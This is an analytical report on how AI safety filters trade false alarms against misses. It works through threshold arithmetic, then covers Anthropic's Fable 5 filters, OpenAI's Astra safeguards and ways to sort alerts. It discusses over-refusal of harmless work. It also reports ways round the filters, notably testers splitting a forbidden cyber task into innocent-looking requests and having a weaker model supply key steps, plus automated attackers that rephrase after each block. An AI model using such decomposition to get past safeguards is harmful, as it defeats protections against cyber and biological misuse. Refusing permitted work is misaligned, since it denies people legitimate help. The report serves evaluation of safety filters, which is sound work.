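This is the same as flagging when p is above F / (F + M). Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply this rule to computer security alerts in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They assume that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance (0.0909) of being real, well below the usual cutoff of 0.5.

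The base rate b is hidden inside p. To bring it out, define the likelihood ratio L as how many times more common a given score is among harmful exchanges than among benign ones. Bayes' rule then becomes

p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

Substituting this into the first inequality gives the cost rule. Flag when

L > (1 − b) / b × F / M

With one harmful exchange in 100,000, the first factor is 99,999. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should fire only on scores that are about 10,000 times more common among harmful exchanges than among benign ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a ratio of about 100 is enough. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the filter should fire on any score that is even slightly more common among harmful exchanges.

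The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about a tenth of the exchanges given a probability of 10% are harmful. Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrate their classifiers' scores before applying the cutoff. But a calibration done on one mix of harmful and harmless traffic fails on another. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set that is half harmful, and an exchange gets a probability of 99%. The likelihood ratio is 99, so in traffic with one harmful exchange in 100,000, the real probability is about 0.1%.

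Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the cost rule reduced losses by orders of magnitude, but they simulated the analysts. One investigated every alert scored above 0.5, another investigated every alert above 0.7, and the third followed the cost rule. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an analyst with a much lower cutoff should do better, so the result mostly confirms the arithmetic behind the rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule under which analysts investigate alerts between 0.45 and 0.55 even if these fall below the cutoff, but it has no effect when the cutoff is 0.0909 because all of those alerts are already above it.

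Estimating F and M is harder. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm from missing a request about biological weapons. The loss from a false alarm also depends on how busy the reviewers are. When they have time to spare, it is a few minutes of paid time, but when the queue is full, they also lose minutes in which they might have found a real case.

### Ceilings and budgets

An operator that can't quantify the harm from each type of error can choose the highest false positive rate it will tolerate and set the threshold to match. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any limit on this rate, a filter gets the highest possible recall by flagging the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios. Such a limit suits filters that block automatically, because each user cares how often the filter interrupts her, not how many other users it interrupts.

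An alert budget suits filters that send alerts to people. While traffic is steady, it gives nearly the same threshold as a ceiling on the false-alarm rate. With 1 million exchanges a day, almost all of them benign, a ceiling of 0.1% allows about 1,000 false alarms a day, and so does a budget of 1,000 daily alerts.

The methods give different results when traffic grows. If traffic doubles with the same mix of requests, the ceiling allows 2,000 false alarms, so recall stays the same but the reviewers have twice as much to read. A budget of 1,000 keeps the reviewers' workload the same, but the operator has to halve the share of exchanges it flags, so recall falls.

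### One thousand alerts from a million exchanges

In an example with invented numbers, a filter scores 1 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the review budget is 1,000 alerts. Within each kind of exchange, scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for ordinary exchanges, 2 for look-alikes and 3 for harmful ones.

Let Q(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies above x. At a threshold t, the filter raises

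alerts = ordinary × Q(t) + look-alikes × Q(t − 2) + harmful × Q(t − 3)

and its recall is Q(t − 3). The operator looks for the t at which the alerts add up to 1,000.

Suppose 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 exchanges, are look-alikes. A threshold of 3.4 gives 334 alerts from ordinary exchanges, 808 from look-alikes and 3 from harmful ones. That is 1,145 in all, which is too many. A threshold of 3.5 gives about 900, so there is room for more. The total reaches 1,000 at about 3.46, where recall is Q(0.46), or 32%. The same search for other shares of look-alikes gives these results:

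| Look-alikes in traffic | Threshold | Ordinary alerts | Look-alike alerts | Harmful alerts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.13 | 867 | 129 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 1% | 3.46 | 271 | 726 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 5% | 4.06 | 23 | 976 | 1.4 | 14% |

The classifier, the number of reviewers and the 10 harmful exchanges are the same in every row. As look-alikes rise from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, they take up nearly the whole review budget, and the number of harmful exchanges the filter catches each day falls from 4.5 to 1.4.

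More look-alikes call for a higher threshold even when reviewers are unlimited, because they make a high score weaker evidence of harm. A score of 3.5 is about 350 times more common among harmful exchanges than among benign ones when look-alikes are 0.1% of traffic, but only about 48 times more common when they are 5%. An operator with unlimited reviewers that followed the cost rule, and counted a miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, would raise its threshold from 3.05 to 3.25 to 4.14 as look-alikes became more common. Its recall would fall from 48% to 40% to 13%.

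If the operator instead caps the false-alarm rate on look-alikes alone at 5%, the threshold stays at about 3.64 and recall at 26%, whatever their share of traffic. The risk of a false alarm for security researchers and novelists would then stay the same from month to month. But if look-alikes made up 5% of traffic, the filter would raise about 2,630 alerts a day, far more than the budget allows.

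Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and thresholds like these sit far out in the tails, where a small departure from the curve can change the number of alerts severalfold. An operator should therefore do this calculation with scores from its own traffic. Whatever shape the distribution takes, if more benign exchanges score near the threshold and the review budget stays fixed, the threshold has to rise.

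### When a more lenient filter catches more

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 3.13 while look-alikes are rare and leaves it there as they grow to 5% of traffic. The filter then raises about 7,270 alerts a day. Its recall is still 45%, but reviewers read only 1,000 alerts, or 14%, chosen at random, so end-to-end recall is at most 6%. Raising the threshold to 4.06 brings end-to-end recall back up to 14%, assuming reviewers judge every case correctly.

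The more lenient filter catches more than twice as many harmful exchanges because reviewers read only the highest-scoring alerts. They could get the same result at the old threshold by reading alerts from the highest score down. The more lenient filter is the right choice for an operator that can't review more than 1,000 alerts.

But the review budget may be wrong. With look-alikes at 5% of traffic, an exchange that scores just below 4.06 has about a 1 in 1,090 chance of being harmful. Leaving it unread makes sense only if a miss is less than about 1,090 times as bad as a false alarm. If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each false alarm costs $5, so the operator is acting as if a miss costs no more than about $5,500.

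That may be reasonable for spam, but it is hard to defend for weapons capable of mass killing. Suppose one in a million missed requests leads to a disaster costing $100 billion. The average miss then costs $100,000, as much as 20,000 false alarms. Under the cost rule, the operator should read about 36,000 alerts a day, which would raise recall to 80%.

Smaller increases also take a lot of review time. To get recall back to 45% with look-alikes at 5% of traffic, the operator would need about 6,270 more reviews a day and would catch three more harmful exchanges. Each additional catch would take about 2,070 reviews, or 172 hours of work. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on the harm, so an operator that screens for both spam and weapons needs separate thresholds, and preferably separate review budgets.

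For the most serious harms, an operator can also change what happens to unread alerts. OpenAI halts a flagged internal process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A shortage of reviewers then interrupts work instead of causing a missed case. In a public chatbot, the same rule would turn every unread false alarm into a block, and 7,270 alerts with 1,000 reviews would produce more than 6,000 such blocks a day.

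Both errors can do harm in a single incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately loosened a type of guardrail, which enabled the attack. The same type of guardrail then hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Raising the threshold everywhere would not have stopped the attack, and lowering it would have made the investigation even harder.

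### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

Each threshold gives a classifier one pair of values for recall and the false positive rate. Plotting these pairs produces the classifier's receiver operating characteristic curve. Changing the threshold moves the operator along this curve, so fewer false alarms mean more misses. A classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from look-alikes can reduce both errors at once.

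In the example with 5% look-alikes, suppose new training lowers the average look-alike score from 2 to 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The operator can then lower its threshold from 4.06 to 3.30 without exceeding 1,000 alerts, and recall rises from 14% to 38%. With the old classifier, the operator would have to review several thousand alerts a day to reach 38% recall. Raising the threshold is therefore at best a temporary fix if such training is feasible.

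OpenAI's new image classifier for child sexual abuse material seems to be an improvement of this kind. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimates, based on images users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Nearly all of the reduction must therefore be in false alarms. In the bell-curve example, cutting the 1,000 alerts by 48% through a higher threshold alone would reduce recall from 14% to 9%.

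OpenAI also estimated that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this restates the same result. If 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or about 1.9.

Figures from the classifier's early users show how much precision depends on where and how a company uses it. At fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a ban is a different outcome from a confirmed image, the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is worse at invideo AI.

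Average recall can also hide large differences between groups. In the test results OpenAI published with the classifier, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and point out that other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures.

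A higher threshold would probably widen this gap. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would lower recall from 61% to about 42% for the worst-served group and from 90% to about 79% for the best-served one. The first group loses more because more of its harmful images score close to the threshold. An operator that raises its threshold to fit a budget should therefore check which groups the extra misses affect. Lowering the threshold for everyone would help but add false alarms, and only a better classifier would avoid that tradeoff.

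Developers can also improve the trade-off by changing the model that the filter monitors. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user might be preparing a display or building explosives, so a model that can only answer or refuse will make the wrong choice for some users. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, and reports that this made the model safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. The gain was largest for dual-use requests, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. This training could also reduce false alarms from a filter that judges the answer as well as the request, since a safe answer to an ambiguous question is less likely to trigger it.

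### Do developers accept more misses to get fewer false alarms?

Developers have an incentive to reduce false alarms by letting the filter miss more harm, since users complain about false alarms and rarely about misses. But a fall in false alarms doesn't show that a developer did this, because a better classifier would produce the same fall. Outsiders need recall and the false positive rate from before and after the change, measured on the same data, to tell which happened.

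Few companies publish all four numbers. OpenAI's estimates for its image classifier cover flags and abusive images found, which is nearly as good, and they count against the suspicion. The evidence from research models is less clear. When López-Ávila and colleagues added benign counterparts to their training data, false refusals fell sharply but misses increased.

Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have become stricter. OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's thresholds, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused protein-design requests. Within a year, Anthropic moved in the other direction by narrowing its biology filter for Fable 5.

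Google may have become stricter as well. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned blog post, collects complaints about an update to the Gemini app in late August 2026. Users said the app had begun refusing harmless fiction and role-play, and one said it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's average rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

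This is weak evidence, since people who notice no change don't post about it, and Google's release notes didn't mention the filters. The AI Downside also says that Gemini still lets explicit images through, which would mean that users got more false alarms without better protection. But it relies on a report from August 9, more than two weeks before the update, which can't show what the stricter filters miss.

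Outsiders who don't know a classifier's error rates also can't measure them with their own tests. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes how staff at companies that buy child-safety classifiers set thresholds incorrectly and assign human reviewers to the wrong work when they lack figures on what a classifier misses.

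## How Anthropic loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with very broad filters, made them stricter within a month, and loosened them in August and September. It explained these decisions publicly but rarely gave figures for false alarms and misses together.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, training a better classifier, or changing its policy on what the classifier should flag. A policy change is easy to mistake for better accuracy. If a company decides that its model may help users find flaws in source code, the filter stops blocking those requests and alerts fall, even if the classifier is no better at telling an attacker from a programmer.

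### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Anthropic's users were already complaining about false alarms in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 reports that month from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The users said the classifier on Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged ordinary software development, cybersecurity teaching material and work in computational structural biology. Some said Claude had refused to process prompts in Russian.

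Thirty reports can't show how often the classifier was wrong, but the complaints about structural biology fit the high refusal rate that Weidener and colleagues measured for Opus 4.7 on benign protein-design prompts.

### The June launch and the safety margin

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went to the public. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

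The biology filter was the broadest. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell. Gene therapy needs this skill, but somebody designing a dangerous virus could use it too. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries at launch, including some that would not help a weapons programme. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic had fixed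 that false alarm by the time the article appeared.

The filter could stop every biologist and still trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the remaining sessions. The overall rate is then 4.96%. Most users would hardly notice the filter, but biologists would effectively be using Opus 4.8.

Many of these false alarms were deliberate, because the requests fell within the safety margin. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

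The margin comes from weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. When a miss could help someone build a biological weapon, an operator should block even requests that are very probably harmless.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a plainly worded harmful request scores 5 and a clever rewording lowers the score to 3.5. The reworded request gets past a filter with a threshold of 4 but not one with a threshold of 3. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning that they get a user into the margin, where requests are mostly harmless, but not as far as the dangerous material.

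In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision to launch with such a wide margin. He argued that users who complained about being sent back to Opus 5% of the time were comparing Fable with a more precise filter that didn't exist yet, when the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time. Anthropic later made a similar case, saying that waiting for a narrower biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a good argument for launching in June, but it is less relevant to how long the margin should have stayed that wide, and it doesn't apply to biologists, who mostly got Opus either way.

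### Four categories of cyber use

Cybersecurity needed finer categories than biology because programmers do defensive security work all the time. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development | Block everything |
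| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, while accepting some false alarms |

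The prohibited activities all help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders still regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection software, but Anthropic blocks these because they are so common in real attacks. Penetration testers do high-risk work every day with their clients' permission. The filter stops legitimate work by both groups, as Anthropic intended.

When Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 in September, it defined them as blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. That count leaves out a penetration tester whose authorised work sets off the filter every day, although each of those alerts blocks a benign user and so is a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

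### What users and testers found

Some of the complaints concerned work that Anthropic meant to allow. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had switched to the weaker model for his routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics. Incident response is in the benign category, so these switches were either mistakes or part of the safety margin. Lee is one user, but the student defenders studied by Campbell and colleagues met similar refusals from older models.

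Companies that test AI models produced better evidence, partly by accident, because the questions they used to measure Fable 5's capabilities turned out to be look-alikes. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Fable fell back on about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

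Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes entirely from questions that the filter stopped and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least that share of the exam. The full share is probably about 40%, since Opus 4.8 will have got a few of the refused questions wrong.

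An operator can use the lower score to see how much ordinary science the filter blocked, and the higher one to see that falling back made little difference to users' results on this exam. It may make more difference on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over all or part of the work, though the tasks that set off the filter may also have been harder. Counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a general average would have hidden the problem.

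The effect of a false alarm also depended on how people reached the model. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically, but customers who connected their software directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. Even in the apps, one false alarm affects more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and that switching back may set off the filter again if the original request is still in the conversation.

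There is also some evidence that false alarms cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla earns money when customers spread their work over several models, so his account isn't neutral, but it suggests Anthropic had a stronger incentive to loosen the filters than user annoyance alone.

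### The filter that users couldn't see

Users who asked about security or biology could see when the filter was triggered, but for requests related to developing frontier language models, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It disclosed this on page 13 of the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Researchers objected so strongly that the company dropped the plan late on June 10. It said that flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

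Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic as saying that hiding the filter had kept false alarms down. Someone who can see each block can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible filter needs a wider margin to withstand repeated probing. Hiding the filter denied attackers this feedback, which let Anthropic target it narrowly and release it with "very few false positives".

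The reasoning is plausible, but the low rate was hard for anyone else to check. A user who doesn't know that the filter has fired can't report a false alarm, and may rely on an answer that the company has deliberately made worse. Secrecy therefore reduces complaints even if it doesn't reduce errors. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a critic of the original plan, welcomed the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

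An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives with the filter visible while the company refined its classifiers. Keeping the filter hidden had made the classifier's task easier; the classifier itself had not suddenly become less accurate. Anthropic published no false positive rate for either the hidden or the visible version.

### A new classifier for the return in July

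On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, it had a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic said that the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more. The 99% figure measures recall on only one known technique, which the company had trained the classifier to stop. A different technique might get past the classifier much more often.

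According to Anthropic, the technique had not exposed anything dangerous. It had produced routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin, and every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious part of that work. Programmers got more false alarms so that the filter could stop something Anthropic considered low-risk. A company might still want to close such a gap in case someone finds a way to get more harmful output through it. Closing this one probably also helped end a suspension that had lasted nearly three weeks.

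### Biology in August

Anthropic loosened its biology filter first. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should flag, to describe benign uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. On August 7, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

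Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and clinicians could get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Fallbacks probably fell by different amounts for these groups, which the average doesn't show. For example, suppose there were 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 on everyday health questions and 10 on professional research. If the update removed 85 of the everyday ones and none of the others, the company could truthfully report an 85% reduction. Patients and students would see 94% fewer fallbacks, but researchers would see no change.

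Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones. Its diagram of the update also shows the boundary closer to the harmful end, with part of the old safety margin now permitted. Training on benign examples that more closely resemble harmful ones could well have improved the classifier, as it did for the small models that López-Ávila and colleagues trained. But we can't tell from the 85% figure how much of the change came from the better classifier and how much from accepting a little more risk.

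The 85% drop in fallbacks also doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through. Suppose 10,000 biology requests a day used to fall back, 10 of them harmful, and 1,500 fall back after the update. If the 8,500 requests that the new classifier lets through are all harmless, it still catches all 10 harmful ones. If it picked those 8,500 at random, it would let through eight or nine of the 10. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total.

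A filter that blocks almost all biology will also block almost every plainly worded request for help with a biological weapon, so retraining could hardly have improved its recall on those requests. It might still have made the classifier better at spotting disguised ones. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate for either version.

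When Anthropic tightened the cyber filter in July, it published a figure for what the filter caught but none for the added false alarms. When it loosened the filters in August, it again published a figure only for what had improved, which this time was the number of false alarms.

### Cybersecurity in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Logan Kelly quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly writes for Waxell, which sells its own controls for AI agents, but Axios reports the same figure. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August reduction rather than a further cut, since Anthropic says it launched Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

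Part of the 60% comes from a policy change. Under the July categories, Anthropic tried to block the search for flaws that other models couldn't find. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in any source code, but its filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software is distributed. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. In September, Anthropic allowed much of the work that had caused a crisis in June, when Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities.

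The new dividing line is probably also easier for a classifier to apply. A classifier can usually detect from the conversation whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program, but not whether another model could have found a particular flaw. Basing the policy on something the classifier can observe should reduce both false alarms and missed harm, even without better training.

Some evidence also suggests that the filter itself became more accurate. Anthropic took a sample of security-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and ran several filters on them. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Tasks such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents had always been classed as benign, so Anthropic had not simply relabelled them. It still credits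 the revised policy for part of the gain. A classifier that no longer has to stop people from looking for flaws in source code is less likely to block them when they fix one.

If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, attackers should have found the filter easier to beat. Anthropic tested this with an automated attacker, a language model that can call the target up to 400 times, see when it has been blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. Fewer false alarms at about the same resistance suggests that the filter improved rather than just moved along the trade-off curve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attacker faces the model's own refusals as well as the filter, and the underlying model changed between the two versions.

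Anthropic also tested recall directly on a set of harmful cyber requests, and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they score at or near the maximum. A saturated test can show that a filter isn't badly broken, but it can't detect a small loss of recall after a policy change or measure how the filter would do on kinds of attacks the test doesn't cover.

Outside testers supplied figures closer to a miss rate. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to extract answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even with no successes on the 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. The test also measures the model and its filter together.

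Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in 10 sessions they split a forbidden task into smaller requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of these they produced a working attack by having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests, so by Anthropic's definition the filter had missed nothing. Recall measured against a policy doesn't count harm that the policy permits, so a narrower policy can let more help through without lowering the measured recall.

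Anthropic does publish both error rates for the model without its filters, measured before and after on the same tests. The tests cover 16 kinds of sensitive topic in seven languages.

| Model and setting | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests not handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, direct connection | 0.01% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5.1, direct connection | 0% | 5.3% |
| Fable 5, Claude app | 0.59% | 0.46% |
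| Fable 5.1, Claude app | 0.34% | 0.47% |

Outsiders can see from this table that the newer model became somewhat more permissive with harmful requests over a direct connection. In the app, which adds safety instructions that a direct connection lacks, it refused fewer benign requests with no measurable loss of safety. The table also shows that the model itself almost never refuses a benign request, so nearly all of the false alarms that frustrated Fable's users must come from the filters. A similar table for the filters would answer most of the questions about the August update.

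Anthropic loosened the filters only partly. It chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and it still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks. The same page lists biology, but not security, among the areas where the filters had the lowest false positive rates as of September, although Anthropic had blocked biology almost entirely in June. Kelly reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards. On that test, the stricter safeguards prevented Fable from completing about one in every 12 tasks that Mythos could do.

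Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps strong filters in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need fewer restrictions to its expanded verification programmes.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI told its users to expect more interruptions from the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to launch. Astra was its first model to reach what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that seem unrelated to security. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch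 than it ultimately wanted.

Kelly presents this as the two companies adjusting their filters in opposite directions in the same week. But Astra was a new and more dangerous model, while Fable 5.1 was an update to a model that had been public since June. OpenAI's position in September was much like Anthropic's at the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic also accepted too many false alarms and promised to reduce them later.

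OpenAI's figures were also one-sided. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company did not estimate how much legitimate work the safeguards would interrupt.

Some of the interruptions come from a kind of filter that Fable's users hadn't complained about. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. A benign look-alike here is an action by the model, such as opening a protected file that the user wanted it to open.

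OpenAI warned that long-running tasks might be affected, probably because each added step is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags one step in 1,000, a task of 20 steps has about a 2% chance of being interrupted, while a task of 500 steps has a 39% chance. The longer task has also used more time and money by the time it stops. In ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and let the work continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

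## Sorting alerts with second classifiers and human reviewers

Anthropic took about two months after launch to narrow Fable 5's biology filter, and an operator with too many alerts may not be able to wait that long. In the meantime, the operator can keep the first classifier unchanged and sort its alerts so that reviewers spend their time on those most likely to be real.

The filter in the first section's example raises 6,080 alerts a day, 90 of them from the day's 100 harmful exchanges. Suppose the operator can pay for 1,000 reviews a day, which is about ten people's work at five minutes per review.

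### Which alerts to read first

The team reviews 1,000 of the 6,080 alerts that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 5,080 a day. After 30 days it holds 152,400 alerts, about 2,260 of them real, and the team would need five months to clear it even if no new alerts arrived.

Reading alerts in order of arrival works badly here because reviewers fall further behind each day. They read 1,000 alerts a day while 6,080 arrive, so by the end of day T they have read only the alerts from the first 1,000 × T / 6,080 days, or about 0.16 × T, and are about 0.84 × T days behind. After nine days they no longer read any alert within a week of its arrival, and after 30 days the alerts they open are 25 days old. They still find about 15 real cases a day, because 1.5% of alerts are real whatever their age, but too late to stop somebody who planned to act within a week of the alert.

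A random sample of each day's new alerts also contains about 15 real cases, none more than a day old. The operator has to accept that nobody will ever read the other 5,080 alerts, which may be hard to defend after an incident. But most of them would also have sat unread for months in the first-come queue.

Reviewers find far more real cases if they start with the highest-scoring alerts. In the first section's example, the top 600 alerts included 50 real cases, so reviewers who checked the top 1,000 would find at least 50. Some commercial tools provide such a ranking. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google service that gives an image or video a higher review priority the more likely it is to be abusive.

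Likelihood alone is a good guide only if all cases are equally serious and take equally long to read. Otherwise the operator should rank alerts by

priority = p × H / m

where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that a review could still prevent, and m is the number of minutes the review takes. Take an alert with a 10% chance of being a $500 scam that a reviewer can check in two minutes. It is worth $25 a minute. An alert with a 1% chance of revealing a plan that would do $1 million of damage is worth $500 a minute, even if it takes 20 minutes to read. The second alert should go first, although it is much more likely to be false.

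Ranking also creates a blind spot. If a type of disguised request scores low, it will probably keep scoring low, so reviewers may never see it. Setting aside a few reviews for a random sample of alerts from the bottom of the list would occasionally show them one.

### Adding a second classifier

Suppose the operator runs a second, more accurate classifier on the 6,080 alerts, and it dismisses 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the real ones. That leaves 599 false alerts and 81 real ones, 680 in all. Precision rises from 1.5% to 12%, and the reviewers can read every remaining alert and still have time for 320 more.

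The second classifier loses nine real cases a day, while reviewers who picked alerts at random would miss 75. If reviewers can read all the alerts that remain, a second classifier beats random selection whenever it keeps a larger share of the real alerts than the share of all alerts that reviewers could have read without it. Here that share is 1,000 / 6,080, or 16%, so even a second classifier that discarded 80% of the real alerts would do better than random selection. Ranking alerts by the first classifier's scores finds at least 50 of the 90 real cases, so a second classifier has to keep more than 56% of them to beat it.

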